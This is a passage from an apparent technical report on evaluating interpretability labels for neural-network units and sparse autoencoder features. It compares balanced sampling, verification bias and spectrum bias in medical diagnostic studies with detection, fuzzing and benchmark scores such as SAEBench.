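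Their formulas explain the test results better than the general rule about imbalance. The inputs that an overly narrow label wrongly excludes are among those that activate the unit most, so they become false positives at the top of the ranking, where AUPRC gives them a large weight. Labeling resembles information retrieval in this respect, so the advice of McDermott and colleagues supports using AUPRC to detect narrow labels.

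But they also warn that selecting models by AUPRC can favor the group with more positives when the data contain two groups with different base rates. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, AUPRC selection improved results much more for the 5% group, and in one version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and mixed where base rates were similar, and it grew with the difference between them. Someone searching for a "vehicle" unit by AUPRC could likewise end up with one that detects common cars well and rare tractors poorly.

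In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures for models that predict a disease or other outcome. They recommend reporting AUROC, a plot that compares predicted with observed risks, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when an outcome is rare. They object to AUPRC and F1 because both ignore true negatives, and so mix up how well a model separates patients with how useful it is. They also apply two criteria to every measure. The correct probabilities should give the best expected score, and the measure should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 is the only one of the 32 measures that fails both.

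This objection is weaker for labeling. A healthy patient benefits when the model spares them an operation, but thousands of images that contain no dog and don't make the feature fire provide little evidence about whether "dog" is the right label. Van Calster and colleagues themselves acknowledge that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some applications outside medicine.

Their advice becomes relevant once someone uses a unit as an alarm. The measure they discuss most is net benefit:

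net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t / (1 − t)

Both shares are fractions of all inputs, and t is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. If up to nine false alarms are acceptable for each real case, t is 0.1 and each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. At a base rate of 1%, the fixed unit has a net benefit of 0.008 − 0.0099 / 9 = 0.0069, which is better than having no alarm. At 0.1%, its net benefit is −0.0003, so having no alarm would be better, even though its AUROC is 0.895 at both base rates.

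## What balanced and top-activating samples do to the score

The scores so far were computed on all of the probe data. This is impractical when a person or a language model has to read every scored input, because a unit may fire on only one input in a thousand. Evaluators therefore score a small sample chosen to include many inputs on which the unit fires, or many examples of the concept. How they choose the sample can change some scores a lot while leaving others unchanged.

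### Balancing by concept and balancing by firing

Balancing by concept means collecting as many inputs with the concept as without it. Medical researchers call this a case-control design, in which they recruit one group of people with a disease and another group without it. If each group is sampled at random, the balanced sample gives accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but not of PPV. The fixed unit from the earlier calculations has a PPV of 0.07 at a base rate of 0.1%, and 0.99 in a balanced sample.

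Balancing by firing means collecting equal numbers of firing and silent inputs, then checking which of them have the concept. This gives the correct PPV, because the firing inputs are a fair sample of all firings, but sensitivity is too high. The medical counterpart is partial verification, in which mostly patients with a positive test get the examination that settles whether they have the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives prostate cancer screening as a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a blood protein, is above a limit such as 4 ng/ml, so most of the cancers that the test missed are left out of the count.

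Suppose a label matches 90% of the inputs on which a unit fires and 5% of those on which it does not. The unit's natural firing rate, meaning its rate in unselected data, is 0.1%.

| | Balanced sample | 100,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, label matches | 90 | 90 |
| Fires, label doesn't match | 10 | 10 |
| Silent, label matches | 5 | 4,995 |
| Silent, label doesn't match | 95 | 94,905 |
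| PPV | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.018 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The firing inputs are the same in both columns, but the balanced sample contains only 100 of the 99,900 silent inputs, and therefore only 5 of the 4,995 where the label matches but the unit doesn't fire. The balanced F1 of 0.92 makes the label look excellent. In the full data, predicting that the unit fires whenever the label matches would be wrong 98 times out of 100.

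Researchers make a related error when they count everyone they didn't examine as healthy. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) models a cancer screening trial in which the test finds 86% of cancers and only a tenth of those it misses are found another way. The trial would report a sensitivity of 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14), or 98%. An evaluator makes the same mistake by assuming, without checking, that the concept is absent wherever the feature is inactive.

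### Recovering the natural values

If the evaluator knows the firing rate q, a short calculation undoes the balancing. Let a be the share of sampled firing inputs that match the label and b the share of sampled silent inputs that match. As shares of all inputs, the four counts are then:

- true positives: a × q
- false positives: (1 − a) × q
- false negatives: b × (1 − q)
- true negatives: (1 − b) × (1 − q)

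Every score can be calculated from these. For example, sensitivity is a × q / [a × q + b × (1 − q)]. With a = 0.9, b = 0.05 and q = 0.001, this gives 0.018, the value in the right-hand column. In effect, each silent input in the sample counts 999 times as much as each firing one. For a sample balanced by concept, the earlier formulas with the base rate p give the scores.

Begg and Greenes published the medical version in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* says their method uses the proportions with and without the disease among the people who had the examination to estimate the numbers among those who didn't. Suppose 100 patients test positive, all have the examination, and 60 are ill. Another 900 test negative, but only 90 of them have the examination, and 9 are ill. Among the examined patients alone, the test's sensitivity is 60 / 69, or 87%. If a tenth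 of all 900 are ill, the test missed 90 people, and its sensitivity is 60 / 150, or 40%.

The correction assumes that only the test result determined who had the examination. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that even the predictive values are wrong if doctors also considered other information about the patient. An evaluator violates the same assumption by choosing silent inputs for their similarity to the firing ones. The value of b then describes only that group of silent inputs, and the evaluator can't apply it to the rest without knowing how likely each input was to be sampled.

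Reweighting cannot correct for inputs that had no chance of being selected. The human raters who checked Network Dissection saw only strongly activating patches, so they could not estimate b. A sample of top activations also leaves out the unit's weaker activations.

The firing rate must also use the same unit as the sample, which in many evaluations is a passage instead of a single token. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, scattered at random, it fires at least once in about 3% of 32-token passages and 23% of 256-token passages. At 23%, the label in the example would have an F1 of 0.87, close to the balanced value. Real firings tend to cluster, which lowers these rates, but using a token rate for a sample of long passages could still make a good label look terrible.

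The correction can also fail because the sample has too few silent inputs. If a label matches none of 100 sampled silent inputs, it could still match up to 3% of all silent inputs (at 95% confidence). For a label that matches 90% of firings, the natural F1 at a firing rate of 0.1% could then be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.95. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 silent inputs without a single match. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes the medical form of this problem. Importance sampling, which Oikarinen and colleagues have applied to labels, can make better use of the same number of samples by drawing more often from the inputs most likely to affect the score.

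### Why the medical measurements look mild

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) measured how study design affects the reported accuracy of medical tests, using 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. They summarized accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

They then estimated how many times higher this ratio is in studies with a given design. A value of 1 means no difference.

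| Design | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 | 0.6 to 37.3 |
| Other case-control designs | 1.1 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| Partial verification | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Different examinations for different patients | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.9 |

The figure of 4.9 comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses, one with a severe overestimate and the other with a much smaller effect. Rutjes and colleagues set out to validate and extend an earlier study by Lijmer and colleagues, which had found a threefold overestimate (interval 2.0 to 4.5) when researchers compared patients with a separate control group.

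The diagnostic odds ratio doesn't change under either kind of balancing, so the two values of 1.1 don't show that balancing is harmless. Taking more firing inputs multiplies true positives and false positives by the same factor, which cancels, and the same happens with true positives and false negatives when someone takes more inputs with the concept. In the example above, the odds ratio is 171 in both columns, even though sensitivity differs by a factor of more than 50. Rutjes and colleagues themselves note that leaving some negative results unexamined tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, which may leave the ratio unchanged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* raises the same objection to both studies.

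Because of this cancellation, recruiting equal numbers of sick and healthy people doesn't change the odds ratio, so the 4.9-fold overestimate must come from which people the researchers recruited. Severe cases are easy to detect, and healthy volunteers rarely give false positives.

Not every control group has this effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* repeats its analysis without the four studies that recruited people not suspected of having the disease, and finds no material change. However, only five studies remained, and the interval around their odds ratio of 280 runs from 69 to 1,130, so a twofold bias could easily go unnoticed.

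### Detection and fuzzing

Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced the most common scores for sparse autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. These scores measure how well a description, used as a yes-or-no classifier, separates the texts on which a feature fires from those on which it doesn't. They use samples balanced between the two.

Detection tests whether a description identifies the right kind of text. A language model reads the description and five short texts in random order, then answers 1 for each text that fits and 0 for each that doesn't. Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether all the marked tokens fit the description. In texts where the feature fired, the marks show where it fired.

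Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply for the same description. One feature was described as verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could recognize the verb once it was marked, but couldn't predict which of the many texts with such verbs would activate the feature.

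Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 firing and 100 silent texts, drawing ten of the firing texts from each tenth of the activation range. In their main setup, the median feature scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the older simulation score and 0.59 for detection.

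They write that detection measures both precision and recall because the sample includes texts where the feature does not fire, which is true within the sample. But they treat firing as the truth, so what they call precision is what this report calls sensitivity. Balancing the sample inflates it, because most features in their data are active on less than 0.1% of the text.

Sampling equal numbers of firings from each tenth of the activation range keeps the estimate of PPV fair. Suppose a description fits 95% of a feature's strongest tenth of firings but only 60% of the rest. Its PPV is 0.64, but an evaluator who looked only at the strongest tenth would report 0.95.

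In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given only a feature's top activations described it as "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. This description scored 0.74 on detection. An explainer given the full range of activations also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its description scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the order was reversed. The full range led the explainer to write a vague description that scored 0.54, while the description from top activations scored 0.89. Showing the explainer a wider range isn't always better, and we can only tell which description is better by using a score that covers weak activations.

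According to Paulo and colleagues, using a mix of top-activating and random samples in simulation scoring reduces noise with little computation but introduces bias. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation measured on such samples often failed to penalize labels that were too broad.

### What current tools report

Two evaluations that are both called automated interpretability can differ in how many non-activating texts they include and which scoring formula they use.

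| Tool | Firing texts per feature | Silent or random texts | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | 100, from ten activation levels | 100 | average of two rates |
| SAEBench | 4, two of them top activations | 10 | accuracy |
| Quirke and colleagues | 50, from ten activation levels | 50 | F1 |

On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their descriptions, the *eleuther_fuzz* page describes a score that averages the share of firing texts that the model accepts and the share of silent texts that it rejects. In the terms used here, these shares are PPV and negative predictive value, and neither depends on how often the feature fires. A description that fits every text scores 0.5, as does one that fits none. But the score is also balanced accuracy with firing as the truth, which failed the test with extra labels.

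*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard set of benchmarks for comparing sparse autoencoders, tests each description on 14 texts: two top activations, two drawn with probability proportional to activation, and ten random ones. The score is the share of texts that a language model classifies correctly. Each text is 21 tokens long, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), so a rare feature will be inactive in nearly all of the random ones. A model that always answered "inactive" would score about 10/14, or 0.71, on such a feature.

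A model that rejects all 14 texts in this benchmark still scores 0.714, because ten of them are random. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on a widely used autoencoder and got an average of 0.839, or 11.7 correct answers out of 14. The model could have reached that average by rejecting all ten random texts and recognizing only 44% of the four firing texts, or by rejecting nine and recognizing 69%.

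Descriptions of very different quality can also get the same accuracy. On a sample of 4 firing and 10 silent texts, a narrow description that fits half of the firing texts and no silent ones has an accuracy of 12/14. So does a broad description that fits every firing text and a fifth of the silent ones. At a natural firing rate of 0.1%, the narrow description has an F1 of 0.67 and the broad one has an F1 of 0.01.

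The average score over many features is repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across Chanin's five runs of the evaluation, but that doesn't make it informative about small design changes. When he trained four similar versions of an autoencoder, three times each, only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between versions that stood out from the variation between training runs and checkpoints, and automated interpretability wasn't one of them.

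Newer benchmarks can inherit these problems. *CE-Bench* (2025) adds two scores based on contrasting texts and applies a penalty that depends on how many features are active. It tunes the size of the penalty for agreement with existing methods, using SAEBench results as ground truth.

According to its project page, Delphi, the open-source library that grew out of the work by Paulo and colleagues, reports F1 and the full table of correct and incorrect answers for each scoring method. Users can get a and b from those counts and calculate q from the activations the library stores. Delphi also has an option to pick silent texts that resemble the firing ones, but using it rules out simple reweighting. Sample sizes have changed as well. The first version of detection that EleutherAI, the group behind Delphi, described in a blog post used twenty silent texts per feature, so its scores aren't directly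 comparable with later ones.

### A comparison that depends on the weights

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, asked whether features are easier to describe if they can only be on or off. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features activate to varying degrees, and many make sense only when strongly active. Quirke and colleagues therefore trained binary versions and compared them with continuous ones on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Most of their networks were transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

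They described 400 features per network, 100 from each of four layers, and tested each description on 50 texts where the feature fired and 50 where it was silent. They chose F1 over accuracy because features are silent far more often than they fire. But a balanced sample removes that imbalance, and using F1 doesn't restore it. In the worked example, balanced accuracy and F1 are almost equal, at 0.925 and 0.923. A vague description also gets a much higher F1 in a balanced sample than at a natural firing rate. One that fits every text gets 0.67 in a balanced sample, compared with 0.002 when the feature fires on 0.1% of texts.

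When Quirke and colleagues counted every feature equally, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer. When they weighted each feature by how often it fires, the binary transcoders often scored slightly lower. The binary transcoders had a few features that fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No continuous feature fired on more than 10% of tokens.

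A few features that fire often can dominate an average weighted by firing frequency. If 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens with an F1 of 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens with an F1 of 0.4, the plain average is 0.895 and the weighted average is 0.48. The plain average describes a feature picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average describes one picked from those active on a random token. The weighted average matters more for explaining what the model is doing with a given text.

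The reversal didn't appear on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where Quirke and colleagues trained each type once:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing F1, features count equally | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing F1, weighted by firing rate | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection F1, features count equally | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Detection F1, weighted by firing rate | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Binary features stayed ahead on all four, although weighting cut their lead in detection from 0.17 to 0.03. Each type had only one training run, so it's unclear whether model size explains the difference from the smaller model. Quirke and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend binary features for most purposes, partly because binary features also reconstruct the model's activity less well.

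Weighting features by firing rate changes how much each one contributes to the average, but it doesn't recover a feature's natural F1, because each score still comes from 50 texts where the feature fires and 50 where it doesn't. One binary feature had perfect scores for a description about the verb "search", even though it didn't fire on some instances of the word in the texts.

### Why researchers balance anyway

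Cost is the main reason evaluators don't use random samples. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 texts per feature costs $588 per 100,000 features, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model. Simulation with the same model costs at least $3,600. If a feature fires on 0.1% of texts, a random sample would need 50,000 texts to include an expected 50 firings, which would raise the cost of detection 500-fold, to $294,000.

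Balanced samples also put all features on one scale. The label in the worked example matches 90% of firing inputs and 5% of silent ones. If these two shares stay fixed, its scores depend heavily on the firing rate:

| Firing rate | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced sample) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.035 |

Ranking features by natural F1 would therefore partly rank them by firing rate, which also depends on the text used. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never fired in 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never fired on the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data.

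These are good reasons to use balanced scores for comparing features with each other. They are weaker reasons for choosing between two descriptions of the same feature, where the firing rate is the same for both and a balanced score can pick the wrong one:

| | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Firing texts that match | 90% | 70% |
| Silent texts that match | 5% | 0.1% |
| F1, balanced sample | 0.92 | 0.82 |
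| F1 at a firing rate of 0.1% | 0.035 | 0.52 |

Neuronpedia's formula would also score the broad description higher, at 0.925 to 0.85. Reweighting would usually correct the order, even with only 100 silent texts. The broad description would match about five of them and the narrow one most likely none, which gives estimates of about 0.035 and 0.82. The narrow description's estimate is too high because 100 texts are too few to catch its rare mistakes, but it still correctly ranks above the broad one.

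## Spectrum bias in medicine and in feature labels

Reweighting corrects for a sample with too many firing inputs only if the sampled firing and silent inputs are each typical of their kind. If they are unusually easy cases, the score will be too high whatever the weights. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the medical version of this problem in 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) recounts their observation that a study can misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Medical researchers call a study's mix of easy and hard cases its spectrum.

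Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Nearly all the women there are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is. The test would look worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

### Why the error rates change

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on who is tested, because some ill people are easier to detect than others and some healthy people are easier to clear. In 1997, Brenner and Gefeller analyzed this effect for diseases that are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, can be defined by a cut-off of 7.0 mmol/L for a person's true fasting blood glucose. Because any single measurement contains some error, someone whose true level is 7.1 will often measure below 7.0, and someone at 6.9 will often measure above it, but someone at 12 will almost never measure below it.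 Wrong results therefore cluster near the cut-off, and both error rates depend on how many people are close to it.

In the following made-up case, two groups of 1,000 people take the same test.

| True condition | Chance of a positive test | Screening | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 0% | 800 | 200 |
| Healthy, just below the cut | 30% | 120 | 200 |
| Ill, just above the cut | 70% | 60 | 200 |
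| Clearly ill | 100% | 20 | 400 |

These numbers give the following results.

| Measure | Screening | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 8% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 62 / 80 = 0.775 | 540 / 600 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | 884 / 920 = 0.96 | 340 / 400 = 0.85 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.23 | 0.12 |

A person with a given condition has the same chance of a positive result in the clinic as in screening. Sensitivity is higher in the clinic because only a third of its ill people are just above the cut, compared with three quarters in screening. Specificity is lower in the clinic because half of its healthy people are just below the cut, compared with 13% in screening.

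Higher prevalence alone would leave both rates unchanged, as in the earlier calculations. But when a whole population shifts toward illness, more people cross the cutoff, and the mix of people on each side also changes.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated spectrum bias with a normally distributed trait. Moving the trait's average changed sensitivity and specificity by about 30% and the likelihood ratios tenfold. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When they instead simulated two well-separated groups, with few people near the cutoff, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% at the same prevalence. Two samples with equal prevalence can therefore give different error rates. The well-separated groups resemble a case-control study that recruits patients in a hospital and controls elsewhere.

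### Evidence from medical tests

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalyzed data on 1,781 women who had a Papanicolaou smear, a test for cervical cancer and its precursors. All of the women also had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, followed by a biopsy if it revealed abnormalities. Disease prevalence was 5% among women who came for routine screening and 62% among those whom doctors referred because of an earlier abnormal smear.

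| Reading of the smear | Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Screening | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Ordinary | Referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Blind | Screening | 75% | 92% | 9.0 |
| Blind | Referral clinic | 89% | 77% | 3.9 |

In the blind reading, pathologists judged the slides without knowing each woman's history. This cut the gap in specificity from 34 percentage points to 15, so much of the original gap probably came from readers expecting to find disease in referred women. The rest may reflect differences between the women themselves.

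Sensitivity can also change when prevalence barely does. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. A DNA test found the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans. Pathologists using microscopes found the bacteria in 96% of the infected Portuguese patients but only 66% of the infected Mozambicans.

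The likely reason is that the Mozambican infections were milder. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 21% of the Mozambicans had a low density of bacteria, compared with 5% of the Portuguese. The same pathologists examined both sets of samples. The laboratories prepared the DNA differently, but Lunet and colleagues argue that any infections missed in Mozambique as a result would make the true sensitivity there even lower.

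Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review of 23 meta-analyses, which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence, while sensitivity had no consistent trend.

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They excluded case-control studies, in which the researchers set the prevalence themselves. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into quarters by prevalence and compared the odds of a correct result across the quarters.

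| Prevalence within the meta-analysis | Odds ratio for a correct positive | Odds ratio for a correct negative |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

If the fixed unit from the earlier calculations followed this pattern, its sensitivity would rise from 0.80 to 0.85 and its specificity would fall from 0.99 to 0.98. These changes are smaller than the odds ratios can make them sound, but the drop in specificity doubles the false positive rate, which matters a lot for a rare concept.

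The direction matches what Brenner and Gefeller's model predicts, but Murad and colleagues could not test whether the mix of patients was responsible. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they used discussed patient mix. They mention several other possible explanations. An imperfect reference standard makes a test look less accurate than it is, and the size of this error can depend on prevalence. Studies may also have used different thresholds for a positive result, and if high-prevalence studies tended to use lower ones, that would also raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Finally, the association may hold in the study samples but not in the populations they were drawn from.

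### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias", because a test's performance naturally varies between groups and the variation isn't an error. Elie and Coste use "spectrum effect" when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and "spectrum bias" when the likelihood ratios differ too. In the second case, anyone who uses the overall values will misjudge how likely a patient is to be ill.

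For example, suppose the staff at the screening site in the made-up case use the clinic's sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 8%, they would calculate that 34% of people who test positive are ill, when the true figure is 63%. The estimate can also be too high. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection with a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a case-control study. At a prevalence of 10%, these values imply that 78% of positive results are correct. In a study of the general population, the sensitivity is 72% and the specificity is 92%, so only half of positive results are correct at that prevalence.

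The distinction between effect and bias is not sharp. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either of those changes, at least one ratio must change too. If sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.45 and the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.05, the positive likelihood ratio stays at 9, but the negative one rises from 0.11 to 0.58. A negative result is then much less reassuring, although a positive result is as strong evidence as before. So when Elie and Coste's analysis finds an effect without bias, the ratios changed too little for the analysis to detect.

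A unit labeled "dog" may detect large dogs in the foreground better than distant ones. This variation is a spectrum effect. Spectrum bias is the mistake of measuring the unit's sensitivity on the large dogs and reporting it for all dogs.

### Severe cases, healthy volunteers and near misses

If we are measuring how well a unit detects dogs, the concept is the disease, and severity is how clearly an image shows a dog. In detection scoring, the description is the test, and the ground truth it has to predict is whether the unit fires. The activation is the continuous trait, and the firing threshold is the cutoff. The inputs with the highest activations correspond to severe cases, and random inputs correspond to healthy volunteers.

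van der Ben and colleagues used this design for their detection scores. The positives were the ten sequences that activated a feature most, and the negatives were ten random sequences. The score was the AUROC with firing as the truth. A comparison of severe cases with healthy controls is also the medical design with the largest overestimate in the study by Rutjes and colleagues, although that estimate was very uncertain. A sample with only top activations and random texts contains almost nothing near the cut, where a description is most likely to fail.

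The hardest negatives are near misses, inputs that don't activate the unit but resemble those that do. Near misses also occur in medicine. The blood protein B-type natriuretic peptide helps doctors diagnose heart failure, but it can also rise in kidney failure. The test's specificity therefore depends on the share of people in the comparison group who have kidney failure.

A label that many features share produces a lot of near misses. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a feature labeled "plural nouns" in a collection where 100 other features have the same label. Suppose each of the 101 features fires on a different 0.1% of texts, and the label matches all of these texts and no others. About 10% of the texts on which the first feature is silent then match its label. The result depends on which silent texts the evaluator uses:

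| Silent texts in the test | Firing texts that match | Silent texts that don't match | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Near misses only | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

In the full data, the feature fires on only 1 in 101 texts that match its label. A score of 0.95 doesn't show this, while a score of 0.50 makes the label look no better than guessing, even though the label rules out 90% of all texts. An evaluator who knows what share of the texts that don't activate the feature are near misses can test near misses and the rest separately, then use that share to combine the results. Murad and colleagues similarly advise medical researchers to analyze patients separately by severity when it varies a lot.

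Two features with the same description must get the same detection score if they fire on the same test texts. If only one of them fires on a text, the description makes the wrong prediction for one of the two, and a test that includes enough such texts will lower the score. *Descriptive Collision* therefore goes too far in concluding that detection scoring, by construction, cannot measure whether a description distinguishes a feature from others with the same label. The conclusion does hold for test sets that contain few near misses, as small random samples usually do.

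The comparison with medicine fails when it comes to choosing a comparison group. Doctors mostly test people with symptoms, so healthy volunteers are a poor comparison group. But a unit processes every input, and most inputs have nothing to do with its label, so random silent inputs are a fair sample of all silent inputs. The only problem is that a small sample contains few near misses.

Top-activating inputs also differ from severe cases in how they are selected. A doctor can judge how advanced a disease is without using the test under study, so a severe case can still test negative. An input's activation, however, is the unit's own output. If we treat the concept as the true condition and the unit as the test, selecting top-activating inputs is like selecting patients by their test results, as in partial verification.

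Medical researchers usually can't redefine a disease to suit a test, but a labeler can change the label. If a unit labeled "dog" never activates on small dogs, "large dog" may be the better label. Near misses can help a labeler find a good label as well as test one.

### What strong and weak activations have in common

Labeling a unit from its top activations assumes that those activations are representative of the rest. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this assumption in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for the sentences in each of four text collections that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model.

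For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each set would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common. On average, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

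Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets, but also in 82% of the sets from randomly chosen directions in the layer. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction then tend to resemble each other, and each collection of sentences covers a different part of the space. Sparse autoencoders, which came later, are designed to find units with a single meaning, so these rates may not apply to them.

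The same unit can also get different labels at different activation levels. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for the best label in each. They used the last layer of an image classifier and allowed labels that combine three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey". For some units, the labels became more specific as activation rose, including one that responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Another unit had unrelated labels in different ranges: windmill, closet and amusement park.

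The lowest range mostly had no specific meaning. In 93% of units, its label was one of a few generic combinations, often just common colors, which La Rosa and colleagues also found in untrained networks. Yet these labels had the highest IoU:

| Activation range | Units with a generic label | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 |
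| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 |

The base rate probably explains much of this. Weak activations and common colors both cover large parts of the images, so they overlap a lot by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover half the pixels have an IoU of 0.33. IoU therefore can't show which activation range has the most meaningful label.

La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units had unrelated labels somewhere in their full activation range. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the share at 31%, looking only at the highest activations. Part of the increase comes from the stricter criterion, because a unit now passes only if its labels are related across all five activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments are subjective.

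In sparse autoencoders, weak activations seem harder to interpret but still meaningful. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a test that needs no description of the feature. A person or a language model sees four texts that activate a feature to a similar degree and one that doesn't activate it, and picks the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the most interpretable features.

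The test drew the odd text from texts that activate other features, without looking for one similar to the four matching texts, so the odd text was usually an easy negative. The test also marked the activating tokens in the matching texts and random tokens in the odd one, which may have made the odd one easier to spot.

In a second version, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different activation level. If a feature had one meaning and were simply on or off, nobody could find that text much more often than by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating text among four of the strongest ones 51% of the time, but found a strong text among four weak ones only about 13% of the time. A likely explanation is that the strongest texts share a narrow pattern, so a weak one stands out, while the weak texts are too varied for a strong one to look out of place. A description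 based only on the strongest texts would then be too narrow for the rest.

### Reliable signals in the top few percent

Some evidence also supports trusting only strong activations. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in transformer activations for each of a set of annotated concepts, then measured how strongly each token (for images, a patch of the picture) activated it. Many tokens that belonged to a concept scored no higher than unrelated ones. On one image collection, even in the best layers, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But most images with the concept contained at least one token above that level.

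Goldberg and colleagues therefore counted a concept as present if any token exceeded a high threshold. With directions from Llama 3.2 Vision, this method gave an F1 of 0.83 on the COCO photographs, compared with 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed the threshold.

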